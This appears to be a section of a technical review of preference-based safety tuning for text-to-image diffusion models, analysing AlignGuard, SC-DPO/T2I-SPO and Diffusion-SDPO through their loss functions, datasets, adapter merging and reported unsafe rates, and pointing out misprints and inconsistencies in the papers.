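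AlignGuard trains on the Diffusion-DPO loss twice for every pair. Write $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x^w, x^l, c)$ for that loss with preferred image $x^w$, rejected image $x^l$ and prompt $c$. Let $x^S$ and $x^U$ be the safe and unsafe images, and $p^S$ and $p^U$ the captions that produced them. The training objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x^S, x^U, p^U)}_{\text{align}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x^S, x^U, p^S)}_{\text{con}}$$

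The images have the same roles in both terms, and only the caption changes. The align term trains the model to be safer by favoring the safe image even though the caption describes the unsafe one. Used alone, it also lets the model reduce the loss by relying less on captions.

The con term penalizes that shortcut. A model that ignored its captions would lose the help that the safe caption gives in denoising the safe image, so its error on that image would rise. Its error on the unsafe image would fall or stay the same, since the safe caption was no help there. The con term would therefore increase. To lower both terms together, the model has to get better at denoising the safe image and worse at denoising the unsafe one under either caption, which means changing how it handles the image content.

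This protects everyday prompts indirectly, because every safe caption in the training set is a rewritten harmful one. Liu and colleagues measured the effect on ordinary captions with FID and CLIPScore. In *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) consider these metrics too coarse to show whether a model still follows its prompts in detail.

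The loss formula in Liu and colleagues' paper is missing two minus signs. As printed, it still favours the safe image, but it pushes hardest on pairs the model already ranks correctly and hardly at all on pairs it ranks wrongly, the reverse of what Diffusion-DPO does. This is more likely a mistake in the paper than the loss they used.

Liu and colleagues set the penalty weight $\beta$ to 5,000, following earlier work. If they average the errors as in the worked example from the first section, a gap of 0.001 between a pair's two error changes would cut the pair's influence on the weights to about 1% of its starting value. Each pair should therefore have little influence after early training, and the tuned model should stay close to the original. They also tried 4,000 and 6,000, and the unsafe rate on CoProV2's test prompts was 0.16 at both 4,000 and 5,000, and 0.21 at 6,000. The increase at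 6,000 is expected, because a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the original.

Those figures do not match the paper's main results, which give an unsafe rate of 0.07, not 0.16, at the same default of 5,000. The supplement does not explain the gap. The comparison of penalty weights may have used a single adapter instead of the merged ones described below, since the paper also reports 0.16 for a single adapter. Several of the comparisons that follow depend on differences about as large as this gap.

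### Why the preferred image is not a refusal

Developers usually train language models to refuse harmful requests. Liu and colleagues tested two image versions of a refusal in place of the safe counterpart. One was a plain black picture, and the other was the unsafe image with a warning sign on top.

| Preferred image in training | Unsafe rate on CoProV2 test prompts |
|---|---|
| Black image | 0.21 |
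| Warning sign over the unsafe image | 0.16 |
| Paired safe image, without the con term | 0.16 |
| Paired safe image, with both terms | 0.07 |

All four versions are much safer than the untuned model, whose rate is 0.51, and the paired safe image works best. This fits the reasoning behind DUO. A black picture shares nothing with the unsafe one, so the loss trains the model to unlearn the people, the setting and the lighting along with the harm, which leaves less of the training signal for the harm itself. Black pictures also did the most damage to ordinary images.

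The warning sign has the opposite problem, because the two images are nearly identical and the loss can favour only the sign itself. Any harmful content the sign leaves visible appears in both images, so the training signal on it cancels out. A warning also doesn't stop Q16 or NudeNet from classifying an image as harmful if they can still detect the content beneath it. The model trained with warning signs did score slightly better on ordinary captions than the one trained with paired safe images, probably because the training changed it less.

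Removing the con term more than doubled the unsafe rate, which is harder to explain because Liu and colleagues added the term to protect the model's ordinary abilities. One plausible reason is that the term shows the model each unsafe image a second time under a different caption, always as the image to avoid. This trains the model to avoid the image whatever the prompt, which should help with prompts it has not seen in training.

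Liu and colleagues also retrained on parts of the dataset. The unsafe rate was 0.19 with 10% of the pairs, 0.16 with 25%, 0.17 with 50% and 0.07 with all of them. They conclude that the method benefits from large datasets and that still larger ones are worth trying. The results support this only weakly. The unsafe rate changed little between 10% and 50% of the data, and CLIPScore on ordinary captions was about 27 in all three reduced runs and 32 in the full one. Both scores improved much more when the data doubled from 50% to 100%, which suggests that the reduced runs differed from the full one in some other way too. For comparison, DUO's defence against nudity prompts stopped improving after about 64 pairs, though that was for one narrow kind of content.

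### One adapter per kind of harm

When Liu and colleagues increased the number of concepts in training, the results got worse. They suspected that the task requires too much understanding of context. A kitchen with knives in it is harmless, but a person threatening someone with a knife is not, and the model has to learn that difference across hundreds of subjects at once. They therefore trained a separate LoRA adapter, which they call a safety expert, for each of the seven categories of harm. Images within one category vary less, so the features that make them harmful should be easier to pick out. Each adapter took 2,000 training steps, or about 2 hours for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 18 hours for SDXL on one GPU.

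They then tested every adapter on every category. The table shows the unsafe rates on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The fourth column gives the lowest rate among the other six adapters in that category.

| Category | Untuned | Its own adapter | Best other adapter | One adapter for all data | Merged adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Harassment | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
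| Violence | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Self-harm | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Sexual | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Shocking | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Illegal | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

Every adapter lowers the unsafe rate in every category, but only the hate and violence adapters have the lowest rates in their own categories. The self-harm adapter ties for the highest rate among the adapters on self-harm prompts. The hate adapter has the lowest average rate, 0.14, and its rate on sexual content is 0.11, compared with 0.16 for the sexual-content adapter.

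Liu and colleagues attribute this to features the categories share. Blood appears in pictures of both violence and self-harm, so an adapter that learns to avoid it helps with both. The hate prompts include sexual slurs, which would account for the hate adapter's success with sexual content.

Another possible explanation is the way Liu and colleagues made the data. They produced all the safe captions with the same instruction, which called for very positive statements. Each adapter, whatever its category, was therefore trained to prefer pleasant pictures to grim ones. A general shift towards pleasant pictures would lower the unsafe rate in every category, and the experiments do not separate this effect from learning about specific harms.

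The case for separate adapters depends on the comparison with one adapter trained on all the data. The paper reports an average unsafe rate of 0.16 for that adapter, which cannot be right because its rates in the seven categories range from 0.16 to 0.22 and average about 0.20. An average of 0.20 is worse than that of five of the seven adapters trained on a single category, and much worse than the merged adapter's 0.07.

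### Merging seven adapters into one

The seven adapters interfere with each other when loaded together, and running them separately multiplies the computation needed for each image. Liu and colleagues therefore combine them into one adapter, the same size as each original, with a procedure they call Co-Merge. They treat each adapter as a network of neurons. All the adapters have the same structure, so neuron 5 in one corresponds to neuron 5 in the others. They assume that different kinds of harm involve different neurons, which would let the merged adapter keep the most useful neurons from each original adapter.

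A toy example with invented numbers shows the procedure. Adapter A is for violence, adapter B for sexual content and adapter C for hate. Each adapter has four neurons, and there are six unsafe prompts, two from each category.

1. The program loads adapter A, runs the generator on the first prompt and records how strongly each of the four neurons responds, ignoring the sign. It repeats this with B and with C.
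2. For each neuron position, the adapter with the strongest response gets one point. On the first prompt, A wins positions 1 and 4, B wins position 2 and C wins position 3.
3. The program does the same for the other five prompts and adds up the points.
4. For each position, the merged adapter copies the neuron from the adapter with the most points.

| Position | Responses to the first prompt (A, B, C) | Points after six prompts (A, B, C) | Merged adapter copies from |
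|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.2, 0.4 | 5, 0, 1 | A |
| 2 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.3 | 1, 4, 1 | B |
| 3 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 | 2, 1, 3 | C |
| 4 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 4, 2, 0 | A |

The merged adapter has four neurons, two from A and one each from B and C. Co-Merge takes each neuron whole from one adapter instead of averaging them, so the neuron at position 3 comes entirely from C, even though C won only half of the prompts there. Every win counts as one point regardless of its size, so C's lead of 0.6 to 0.5 counts as much as A's lead of 0.9 to 0.4 at position 1. A merged neuron may also receive its input from neurons that came from another adapter, a combination that never occurred in training. There is no guarantee that this works, and the support for it is experimental.

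In the real system, the program does this for seven adapters with 100 prompts, spread evenly over the categories. Using only 10 prompts raised the unsafe rate from 0.07 to just 0.08. Liu and colleagues compared Co-Merge with two existing ways of merging. Adding up the adapters' weights in fixed proportions gave an unsafe rate of 0.25 and produced images unrelated to their prompts. TIES, a published method that resolves conflicts between the changes before combining them, had an unsafe rate of 0.09, but its images of ordinary scenes were clearly worse than Co-Merge's. Liu and colleagues point out that neither alternative uses prompts, whereas Co-Merge uses them to identify which neurons respond to unsafe requests.

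The merged adapter is also safer than each specialist in that specialist's own category. On hate prompts it scores 0.06, compared with 0.11 for the hate adapter. Keeping the best parts of each adapter would not predict this much improvement, since the merged adapter has lost many of the hate adapter's neurons. Shared features may explain it, as the other adapters also help with hate prompts. A simpler possibility is that picking the strongest response at every position produces an adapter that changes the generator more than any of the originals did. Liu and colleagues do not report a test that would distinguish these explanations, such as increasing a single adapter's strength until it changes the model by the same amount.

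Liu and colleagues found that a higher adapter rank, which gives an adapter more freedom to change the model, makes the model safer. The unsafe rate falls from 0.07 at the default rank of 4 to 0.03 at ranks 8 and 16, but the quality of ordinary images falls steadily as the rank rises. They kept rank 4 as a compromise.

### Unsafe rates before and after

They tested the final models on CoProV2's 8,000 held-out prompts and on the two human-written collections.

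| Generator | Test prompts | Untuned | With AlignGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CoProV2 | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | I2P | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Unsafe Diffusion | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| SDXL | CoProV2 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| SDXL | I2P | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| SDXL | Unsafe Diffusion | 0.47 | 0.11 |

Liu and colleagues also released an aligned Stable Diffusion 2.1 in February 2025, and their supplement shows example images from it. (In its discussion of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the paper gives the I2P result as 0.08, but its own table has 0.11 there and 0.08 for SDXL.)

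The tuned model's score of 0.07 on CoProV2 prompts is about as low as this test can reliably measure, because the classifiers wrongly flag 6% of the images an untuned model makes from ordinary photo captions.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, AlignGuard removes about 86% of the flagged images for CoProV2 prompts, but about 69% for the human-written prompts in I2P and Unsafe Diffusion. CoProV2's test prompts are the easiest case because they come from the same language model, instructions and list of concepts as its training prompts.

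In a further test, reported in the supplement, Liu and colleagues collected 8,000 prompts on 200 concepts that CoProV2 does not contain. The unsafe rate fell from 0.41 to 0.06 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 0.45 to 0.06 on SDXL, which is about as good as on familiar concepts. Unfamiliar concepts therefore seem to be less of a problem than the way people write prompts. CoProV2's captions are short and name the harmful thing outright, whereas many I2P prompts look innocent and still lead to harmful images. Training only on explicit captions gives a model no examples of such prompts.

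Liu and colleagues also showed 23 volunteers images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and, for those made from 35 unsafe prompts, asked how far they agreed that the image contained no gore, sexual content or offensive material. The volunteers rated AlignGuard's images much better than those of the methods it was compared with. These ratings are a useful check because they do not depend on Q16 or NudeNet, but 35 prompts spread over seven categories is only about five per category.

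The paper's examples also suggest that the tuned models change only part of the picture. In one, the tuned SDXL keeps a man's pose from the unsafe version and drops the disturbing elements. Liu and colleagues see this as a benefit of training on paired images, but they chose the examples themselves and did not measure how often it happens.

In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, AlignGuard also had lower unsafe rates than the three erasure and guidance methods that Liu and colleagues ran with the category names, and it was more robust than ESD to adversarial prompts. DUO is a closer comparison because both methods tune on image pairs with the same basic loss. DUO's code could not train on several categories together, so Liu and colleagues used it to tune two copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, one against violence and one against nudity.

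| Test prompts | Untuned | DUO for violence | DUO for nudity | AlignGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoProV2, violence | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| I2P, violence | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| CoProV2, sexual | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| I2P, sexual | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.11 |

DUO's nudity version barely lowers the unsafe rate on sexual prompts, although Park and colleagues measured a defence rate of nearly 90%. They used NudeNet alone to look for exposed bodies, while the unsafe rate here also includes anything that Q16 classifies as inappropriate, so an image can still count as unsafe after the nudity is removed. DUO's violence version does better on sexual prompts than its nudity version, which also suggests that the classifiers are reacting mainly to something other than exposed skin. AlignGuard lowers this broader rate much further than DUO, both on prompts like those it trained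 on and on I2P. The table is weak evidence of how well DUO removes nudity itself.

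## SC-DPO and LibraAlign-100K: scoring quality and safety together

DUO and AlignGuard treat the safe image as the better one in every pair, however poor it looks. In *Towards NSFW-Free Text-to-Image Generation via Safety-Constraint Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), Ruan, Wu and colleagues, based mainly at Beihang University in Beijing, think this is why safety-tuned generators lose image quality. (NSFW stands for "not safe for work".) Their method, SC-DPO, gives every image two scores, one predicting how much people would like it and the other measuring how harmful it is. It combines the scores to decide which image in a pair the generator should learn to prefer.

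*The Path to Reconciling Quality and Safety in Text-to-Image Generation* is a later rewrite of the SC-DPO paper, which was first posted in April 2025. It renames the method T2I-SPO and replaces the original dataset, SCP-10K, with the larger LibraAlign-100K. Image scoring is the same in both versions.

### Relabelling pairs by a combined score

Write $r(x,c)$ for the preference score of image $x$ under prompt $c$, and $h(x)$ for its safety cost, which is higher for more harmful images. The combined score is

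$$R_\lambda(x,c) = r(x,c) - \lambda\,h(x)$$

The preference score comes from PickScore, a model that learned from people's choices between two images for the same prompt. The cost comes from a model that Ruan and colleagues trained themselves. The weight $\lambda$ sets how many preference points one unit of harm cancels. For each training pair, they compute $R_\lambda$ for both images, mark the higher-scoring one as preferred, whatever the original label was, and then run ordinary Diffusion-DPO on the relabelled pairs. (Both versions of the paper print that loss without the minus sign before the penalty weight, which would train the model towards the rejected image. The tuned models do become safer, so this is almost certainly a misprint.)

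Suppose the unsafe image in a pair has a preference score of 22 and a cost of 3, while the safe one has a preference score of 20 and a cost of −1. Before cost is counted, the unsafe image ranks higher because it matches the harmful prompt better.

| $\lambda$ | Unsafe image | Safe image | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 20 | unsafe |
| 0.15 | 21.55 | 20.15 | unsafe |
| 0.5 | 20.5 | 20.5 | tie |
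| 1 | 19 | 21 | safe |

The label flips at $\lambda = (22-20)/(3-(-1)) = 0.5$. Below that value, this pair trains the generator to favour the harmful image. Ruan and colleagues use 0.15, so a safe image that trails by one preference point needs a cost about 6.7 lower to win. On the sexual prompts of NSFW-56K, a public test set, images from untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 have an average cost of 0.50, and those from the tuned model −7.47. That gap of 8 is equivalent to about 1.2 preference points, while the average preference scores differ by only 0.6, so typical unsafe images should lose. An unsafe image can still win if it is much more attractive than its safe counterpart, which cannot happen in DUO or AlignGuard.

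*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) had already used the same combined score for language models. It repeats the DPO derivation with $r-\lambda h$ in place of $r$, which leaves the formula for the ideal model otherwise unchanged. The proof that tuning on relabelled pairs leads to this model assumes that the labels are drawn at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities. With $\lambda = 0.55$ in the example, the safe image scores 20.55 against 20.35, so a random draw would mark it as preferred about 55% of the time. Ruan and colleagues always mark it as preferred. A near tie therefore counts as much in training as a pair whose scores are far apart, and changing $\lambda$ has no effect unless it flips some labels. Once $\lambda$ is large enough for the safe image to be preferred in every pair, raising it further changes nothing. Ruan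 and colleagues note that the method then becomes safety-only tuning of the kind AlignGuard uses.

### A model that scores harm

The combined score requires a measure of how harmful an image is, but Q16 and NudeNet only sort images into harmful and harmless. The safety cost model instead uses CLIP's frozen image encoder and a small trained adapter that turns the encoder's output into a single cost. Ruan and colleagues started from 15,000 harmful prompts and trained the adapter on 80,000 image pairs labelled by GPT-4o.

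They trained it with a contrastive loss, which pushes the more harmful image's cost above the other's. For language models, the usual form is $-\log\sigma(h(x^U)-h(x^S))$, where $h$ is the cost, $x^U$ is the unsafe item and $x^S$ is the safe one. With the example's costs of 3 and −1, this loss is 0.018, compared with 0.693 if the costs were equal.

A loss of this kind constrains only the cost difference within each pair, so two safe images from different pairs could end up with costs of −1 and −5. At $\lambda=0.15$ that difference amounts to 0.6 preference points, enough to outweigh a real difference in quality. Ruan and colleagues therefore add a cost-anchoring term that penalizes variation among the costs of safe images. If all safe images have about the same cost, their ranking depends almost entirely on the preference score.

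### Where the pairs come from

For SCP-10K, Ruan and colleagues used GPT-4 to pick prompts with harmful meanings from DiffusionDB, a collection of real users' prompts. SDXL generated an unsafe image from each prompt. GPT-4 then rewrote the prompt with a milder meaning, and SDXL edited the image to match the new prompt.

The SC-DPO paper calls its editing step safety-aware inpainting. In standard inpainting, a mask marks the region to redraw. At each denoising step, the program uses the model's output inside the mask and a noised copy of the original picture outside it. Only the marked region changes, which suits preference pairs. However, the procedure described in the paper's first version passes the whole unsafe image through SDXL's image-to-image mode with the milder prompt. This is closer to DUO's SDEdit pairs, and it can alter harmless parts of the scene.

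The 7,000 pairs made this way are mixed with 3,000 pairs for harmless prompts from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of images that people had compared. Like AlignGuard's con term, the harmless pairs help keep the model following its prompts, but they use ordinary requests instead of rewritten harmful captions. Both images in a harmless pair are safe, so the better-liked one is labeled the winner, which gives the model some training on what users like.

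LibraAlign-100K changes the proportions and adds many more pairs.

| | SCP-10K | LibraAlign-100K |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of one harmful and one safe image | 7,000 | 8,265 |
| Pairs of two safe images | 3,000 | 2,495 |
| Additional coarse pairs | none | about 90,000 |

Ruan and colleagues tune the generator only on a subset called LibraAlign-HF, so the total of about 100,000 overstates how much data shaped the generator directly. (One table in the paper gives the total as 90,760, but the parts add up to 100,760.)

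SDXL generated both images in SCP-10K's harmful pairs, but the main experiments tune Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older and weaker model. The preferred images may therefore be better than any that Stable Diffusion 1.5 could generate, so part of any gain in quality could come from imitating a stronger model.

### More weight for slow pairs

Some pairs barely improve during training, which Ruan and colleagues attribute to conflicting updates from different pairs. Their dynamic focusing mechanism identifies these pairs and gives them extra training.

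1. For each pair, the program keeps the losses from the last $m$ training steps and computes how fast they have fallen on average.
2. If that rate stays below 0.2 times the average rate for the batch, the program counts the pair as hard.
3. It tries several alterations on both images, such as sharpening, shifting the colours or adding a little noise, and picks the one that changes the pair's gradient most.
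4. It adds the altered copy to the current batch. The original pair stays in the training set, and the copy is used only once.

The average rate in step 1 simplifies, because the intermediate losses cancel:

$$v = \frac{\mathcal{L}^{\,t-m+1} - \mathcal{L}^{\,t}}{m-1}$$

The rate depends only on the oldest and newest losses. If a pair's loss went from 0.69 to 0.67 over four readings, its rate is about 0.007. With a batch average of 0.05, the threshold is 0.01, so the program treats the pair as hard. But Diffusion-DPO draws a random denoising step and a random noise field each time, so two single readings can differ for reasons unrelated to learning. A pair that the model has already learned also has a slowly falling loss, so the formula treats it as hard too.

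The evidence for the mechanism is that the loss falls faster and ends lower with it. This does not show that the generator becomes safer, because the Diffusion-DPO loss can fall while the model gets worse at generating both images in a preference pair.

### Safety results

Ruan and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 15,000 steps, which took about six hours on six consumer graphics cards. Their baselines include AlignGuard, Safe Latent Diffusion, ESD, UCE and RECE. UCE and RECE are erasure methods that calculate new cross-attention weights directly instead of training them step by step. The table shows unsafe rates in percent, and its last column shows PickScore on the full I2P set.

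| Model | I2P, sexual | NSFW-56K, sexual | I2P, all seven categories | PickScore, I2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 31.90 | 57.05 | 35.49 | 19.56 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (strong) | 11.92 | 36.35 | 18.83 | 19.45 |
| ESD | 5.05 | 14.05 | 21.31 | 19.11 |
| UCE | 5.80 | 14.65 | 24.15 | 18.82 |
| RECE | 4.70 | 13.70 | 23.52 | 19.14 |
| AlignGuard | 10.53 | 19.80 | 13.18 | 18.94 |
| T2I-SPO | 4.40 | 13.65 | 17.07 | 19.61 |

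T2I-SPO has the lowest rate on sexual prompts, though its lead over RECE is too small to mean much. On the full set, T2I-SPO produces about 30% more flagged images than AlignGuard. The first version of the paper left AlignGuard out of the seven-category comparison and ranked SC-DPO first. AlignGuard's figure here is close to the 11% that Liu and colleagues measured themselves, so the Beihang group does not seem to have put it at a disadvantage.

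The rates on sexual prompts also depend on the criterion for flagging an image. On I2P's sexual prompts, a second table in the first version gives 54.14% for the untuned model and 14.61% for SC-DPO, instead of 31.90% and 4.40%. The lower figures probably count only images that NudeNet detects, and the higher ones probably also count images that Q16 flags. On the broader count, SC-DPO still cuts the rate by nearly three quarters, but about one in seven of its images is flagged, so it no longer looks close to solving the problem.

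The count of exposed body parts has a similar weakness, because it includes feet, bellies and armpits. On NSFW-56K, NudeNet found 303 exposed parts in T2I-SPO's images, 313 in ESD's and 470 in AlignGuard's. Counting only breasts, genitals and buttocks, it found 68 for T2I-SPO, 47 for ESD and 37 for AlignGuard. On I2P's sexual prompts, T2I-SPO does have the fewest detections by this narrower count, with 4 against 7 for RECE, 16 for ESD and 30 for AlignGuard.

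Illegal activity was the one category that got worse, with an unsafe rate of 19.81% for SC-DPO against 10.18% for the untuned model. The three baselines in that table also raised the rate, but by less. Ruan and colleagues suggest that illegal content was rare in their training data, which could explain a lack of improvement but hardly an increase. *When Safety Collides* (2026) describes a similar problem in inference-time guidance, where steering away from one kind of harm can lead to another. The increase may also be due to the low starting rate, since Schramowski and colleagues found 34% for the same category with the closely related Stable Diffusion 1.4.

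T2I-SPO resisted adversarial prompts from two published attack methods better than ESD and UCE did, though the second attack still often succeeded. Under the two attacks, 5.5% and 30.2% of T2I-SPO's images were unsafe, compared with 9.0% and 33.8% for ESD and 12.0% and 36.8% for UCE.

The rewritten version of the paper reports exactly the same unsafe rates, body-part counts and preference scores for T2I-SPO as the first version reported for SC-DPO, although the training data changed between versions. Retraining on different pairs would almost certainly have changed the figures slightly. The results probably come from the original model, so they provide little evidence about whether LibraAlign-100K is a better training set than SCP-10K.

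### Quality on ordinary prompts

Ruan and colleagues used several models that predict human preferences to score images generated from harmless prompts. This table shows the results on prompts from Pick-a-Pic; higher scores are better.

| Model | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 20.5 | 25.8 | 0.161 | 27.5 |
| RECE | 20.3 | 25.8 | 0.071 | 26.2 |
| AlignGuard | 20.1 | 25.6 | −0.106 | 25.9 |
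| T2I-SPO | 20.4 | 26.0 | 0.282 | 27.0 |

T2I-SPO beats the untuned model on HPSv2 and ImageReward, and where its scores fall, they fall less than those of RECE and AlignGuard. The pattern is the same on two other sets of harmless prompts. CLIPScore is 0.3 to 0.6 below the untuned model's on all three sets, so the images probably match their prompts slightly less well. PickScore, the score used to label the training pairs, is also 0.1 lower on each set.

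The harmless pairs train the generator to draw pictures that people like, which can improve it with or without the harmful pairs. A comparison with the untuned model also counts this improvement as an effect of safety tuning. Measuring how much safety tuning lowers image quality would require comparing T2I-SPO with the same generator tuned on the harmless pairs alone, but the baselines include no such model.

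The first version also reports scores on COCO captions. SC-DPO's CLIPScore equals the untuned model's 26.6, while AlignGuard's is 25.7. SC-DPO's FID of 19.4 is better than AlignGuard's 22.3, though a milder setting of Safe Latent Diffusion scores slightly better, at 18.8. The table gives no FID for the untuned model, so the FIDs may measure distance from that model's images rather than from real photographs. If so, they measure how much each method changed the images, not how realistic the images are.

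The rewritten paper adds an overall measure, UAScore, which averages a quality part and a safety part:

$$\text{UAScore} = \tfrac12\,\sigma(\text{PS}-19.31) + \tfrac12\,\sigma(-2.62-\text{SC})$$

Here PS is the average PickScore, SC is the average safety cost, and the two constants are averages for an unaligned model. T2I-SPO gets the best UAScore on all three sets of harmful prompts, with 0.784 on the full I2P set. Both parts of the UAScore come from the models that labelled T2I-SPO's training pairs, which gives it an advantage over methods trained in other ways.

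Improving safety also raises UAScore only weakly. On the full I2P set, the untuned model's average cost of −4.21 already gives it 0.83 out of 1 on the safety part of the formula. AlignGuard scores 0.97 with a cost of −6.14, and T2I-SPO scores 0.99 with −7.73. Most of the difference between tuned models therefore comes from PickScore, including nearly nine tenths of T2I-SPO's lead over AlignGuard. The untuned model has a slightly higher UAScore than AlignGuard (0.696 versus 0.690), although its unsafe rate is almost three times as high.

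### What a single weight can and cannot express

Ruan and colleagues conclude that the combined score lets a generator avoid the trade-off between quality and safety. This is plausible for harmless prompts. If anchoring works, safe images all get about the same safety cost, so the cost cancels out of the comparison and training improves quality as it would without any safety term. The conflict remains for harmful prompts, because PickScore partly measures how well an image matches its prompt, and the safe image is not supposed to match.

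Their results fit this distinction. Many I2P prompts look innocent, so a safe picture can follow them closely, and T2I-SPO's PickScore there is slightly higher than the untuned model's. On NSFW-56K, where the untuned model produces unsafe images much more often, PickScore falls from 19.77 to 19.14. In their test of $\lambda$, lower values made the model less safe and high values reduced CLIPScore on COCO captions, so they chose 0.15 as the best compromise.

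A fixed $\lambda$ sets how much preference to give up for a reduction in harm, and in theory it can also enforce a limit on average harm. Liu, Zheng and Sun proved that maximizing preference while keeping average harm below a limit has the same optimum as maximizing $r-\lambda h$, with the usual penalty for departing from the reference model, if $\lambda$ has the right value. To find that value, their method raises $\lambda$ when the tuned model's average harm is above the limit and lowers it when the harm is below.

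They tested this on a language model with a cost limit of 0. Ordinary DPO reached an average reward of 6.16 but a cost of 12.45. With $\lambda=1$, the reward was 2.90 and the cost −9.47, far below the limit. With $\lambda=0.4$, the reward rose to 4.26 and the cost stayed under the limit at −0.58, but the reward was still well below that of ordinary DPO.

Other language-model methods also tie the penalty to a limit. *Safe RLHF* (2023) alternates between updating $\lambda$ and updating the model during training. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) keeps $\lambda$ fixed but applies the penalty only when the average cost of a batch exceeds a threshold. T2I-SPO has a fixed weight and no limit, so its training doesn't guarantee a particular level of safety.

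Even the right $\lambda$ controls only an average, so a model can meet a limit on average cost while occasionally generating an extremely harmful image. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes later language-model methods that replace this limit with stricter conditions, such as a safety guarantee that holds with high probability.

The published averages for T2I-SPO show that a method can have a better combined score, the measure used to label T2I-SPO's training pairs, and still produce far more unsafe images. On NSFW-56K, the strong setting of Safe Latent Diffusion has a PickScore of 19.28 and a cost of −7.26, which gives a combined score of 20.37 at $\lambda=0.15$. T2I-SPO scores slightly lower, at 20.26, but the classifiers flag only 14% of its images, compared with 36% of Safe Latent Diffusion's.

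A weighted sum also cannot rule out harmful images, because a high enough preference score can outweigh the harm at any value of $\lambda$. SafeDPO, a language-model method, avoids this trade-off by swapping a pair's labels when only the preferred answer is unsafe. It keeps the human ranking when both answers are safe and, according to *BSO* (2026), adds a safety margin to the loss. Applied to images, the same labelling rule would keep the harmless pairs that protect quality and never rank a harmful image above a safe one. It would need a reliable yes-or-no judgement of harm for every image, however, and would treat a mildly suggestive picture and an extremely violent one alike.

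A single weight $\lambda$ also sets the same trade-off between quality and safety for every kind of harm. A developer might accept some stylized violence for a better picture but no sexual content at all, and $\lambda$ cannot capture that preference unless the cost model scores the two kinds of harm very differently.

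## SafetyBPO and other repairs to the training objective

DUO, AlignGuard and SC-DPO obtain and label their image pairs in different ways, but all three train on the Diffusion-DPO loss. This loss can fall while the model gets worse at denoising the preferred image, and better pairs do not fix that. In a safety pair, the preferred image is the safe one, which is the kind of image the tuned model is supposed to generate.

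In the first section's example of this fault, the loss fell to 0.049 even though the errors on both images rose. By then the pair's influence on the weights had dropped to about a tenth of its starting value, so later training would do little to reduce the error on the preferred image.

DUO adds an output-preserving term, and AlignGuard makes a second pass under a harmless caption. Both limit the side effects of tuning, but neither stops the error on the preferred image from rising. Diffusion-SDPO, SafetyBPO and DETONATE change the objective itself.

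### A limit on the push away from the rejected image

Fu and colleagues proposed Diffusion-SDPO in November 2025. They also call it "Safe DPO", but "safe" here means only that the preferred image does not get worse. They trained and tested it on general preferences, not on harmful content.

Write $L^w$ and $L^l$ for the amounts by which the tuned model's errors on the preferred and rejected images exceed the reference model's. Each training step tries to lower $L^w-\lambda L^l$, where $\lambda$ is the weight on the rejected image (unrelated to the $\lambda$ in SC-DPO). Standard Diffusion-DPO corresponds to $\lambda=1$. With learning rate $\eta$, a step moves the model's weights by $-\eta(\nabla L^w-\lambda\nabla L^l)$. If the step is small, the preferred image's error changes by about

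$$\Delta L^w \approx -\eta\left(\|\nabla L^w\|^2-\lambda\,\nabla L^w\cdot\nabla L^l\right)$$

The dot product $\nabla L^w\cdot\nabla L^l$ is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. Pushing up the error on the rejected image then pushes up the error on the preferred one too. To keep the preferred image from getting worse, $\lambda$ must satisfy

$$\lambda\le\frac{\|\nabla L^w\|^2}{\nabla L^w\cdot\nabla L^l}$$

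If the dot product is zero or negative, any $\lambda$ will do.

A model with two weights shows the effect. Suppose the gradients are $(1,0)$ for the preferred image and $(2,1)$ for the rejected one. Their dot product is 2 and the squared length of the preferred gradient is 1, so the limit is 0.5. The table gives the changes after one step, in units of the learning rate.

| $\lambda$ | Error on preferred image | Error on rejected image | Gap between them |
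|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (standard) | +1 | +3 | +2 |
| 0.5 (the limit) | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.75 | −0.25 |

The standard step widens the gap fastest but damages the preferred image. At the limit, the gap still widens, without damage to the preferred image. Below the limit, the model improves on the preferred image, but in this example it improves even more on the rejected one.

Computing both gradients over all of a real model's weights made training about 72% slower. Fu and colleagues therefore use the gradients with respect to the model's output. For a squared error, such a gradient is simply the predicted noise minus the true noise, which the program already has. Calling these differences $g^w$ and $g^l$, they set

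$$\lambda_{\text{safe}}=(1-\mu)\,\frac{\|g^w\|^2}{g^w\cdot g^l}$$

and keep the result between 0 and 1. The margin $\mu$ allows for the error in this shortcut. The calculation adds about one second to a training step of three minutes. The guarantee is only approximate, and Fu and colleagues note that it weakens where the loss surface curves strongly.

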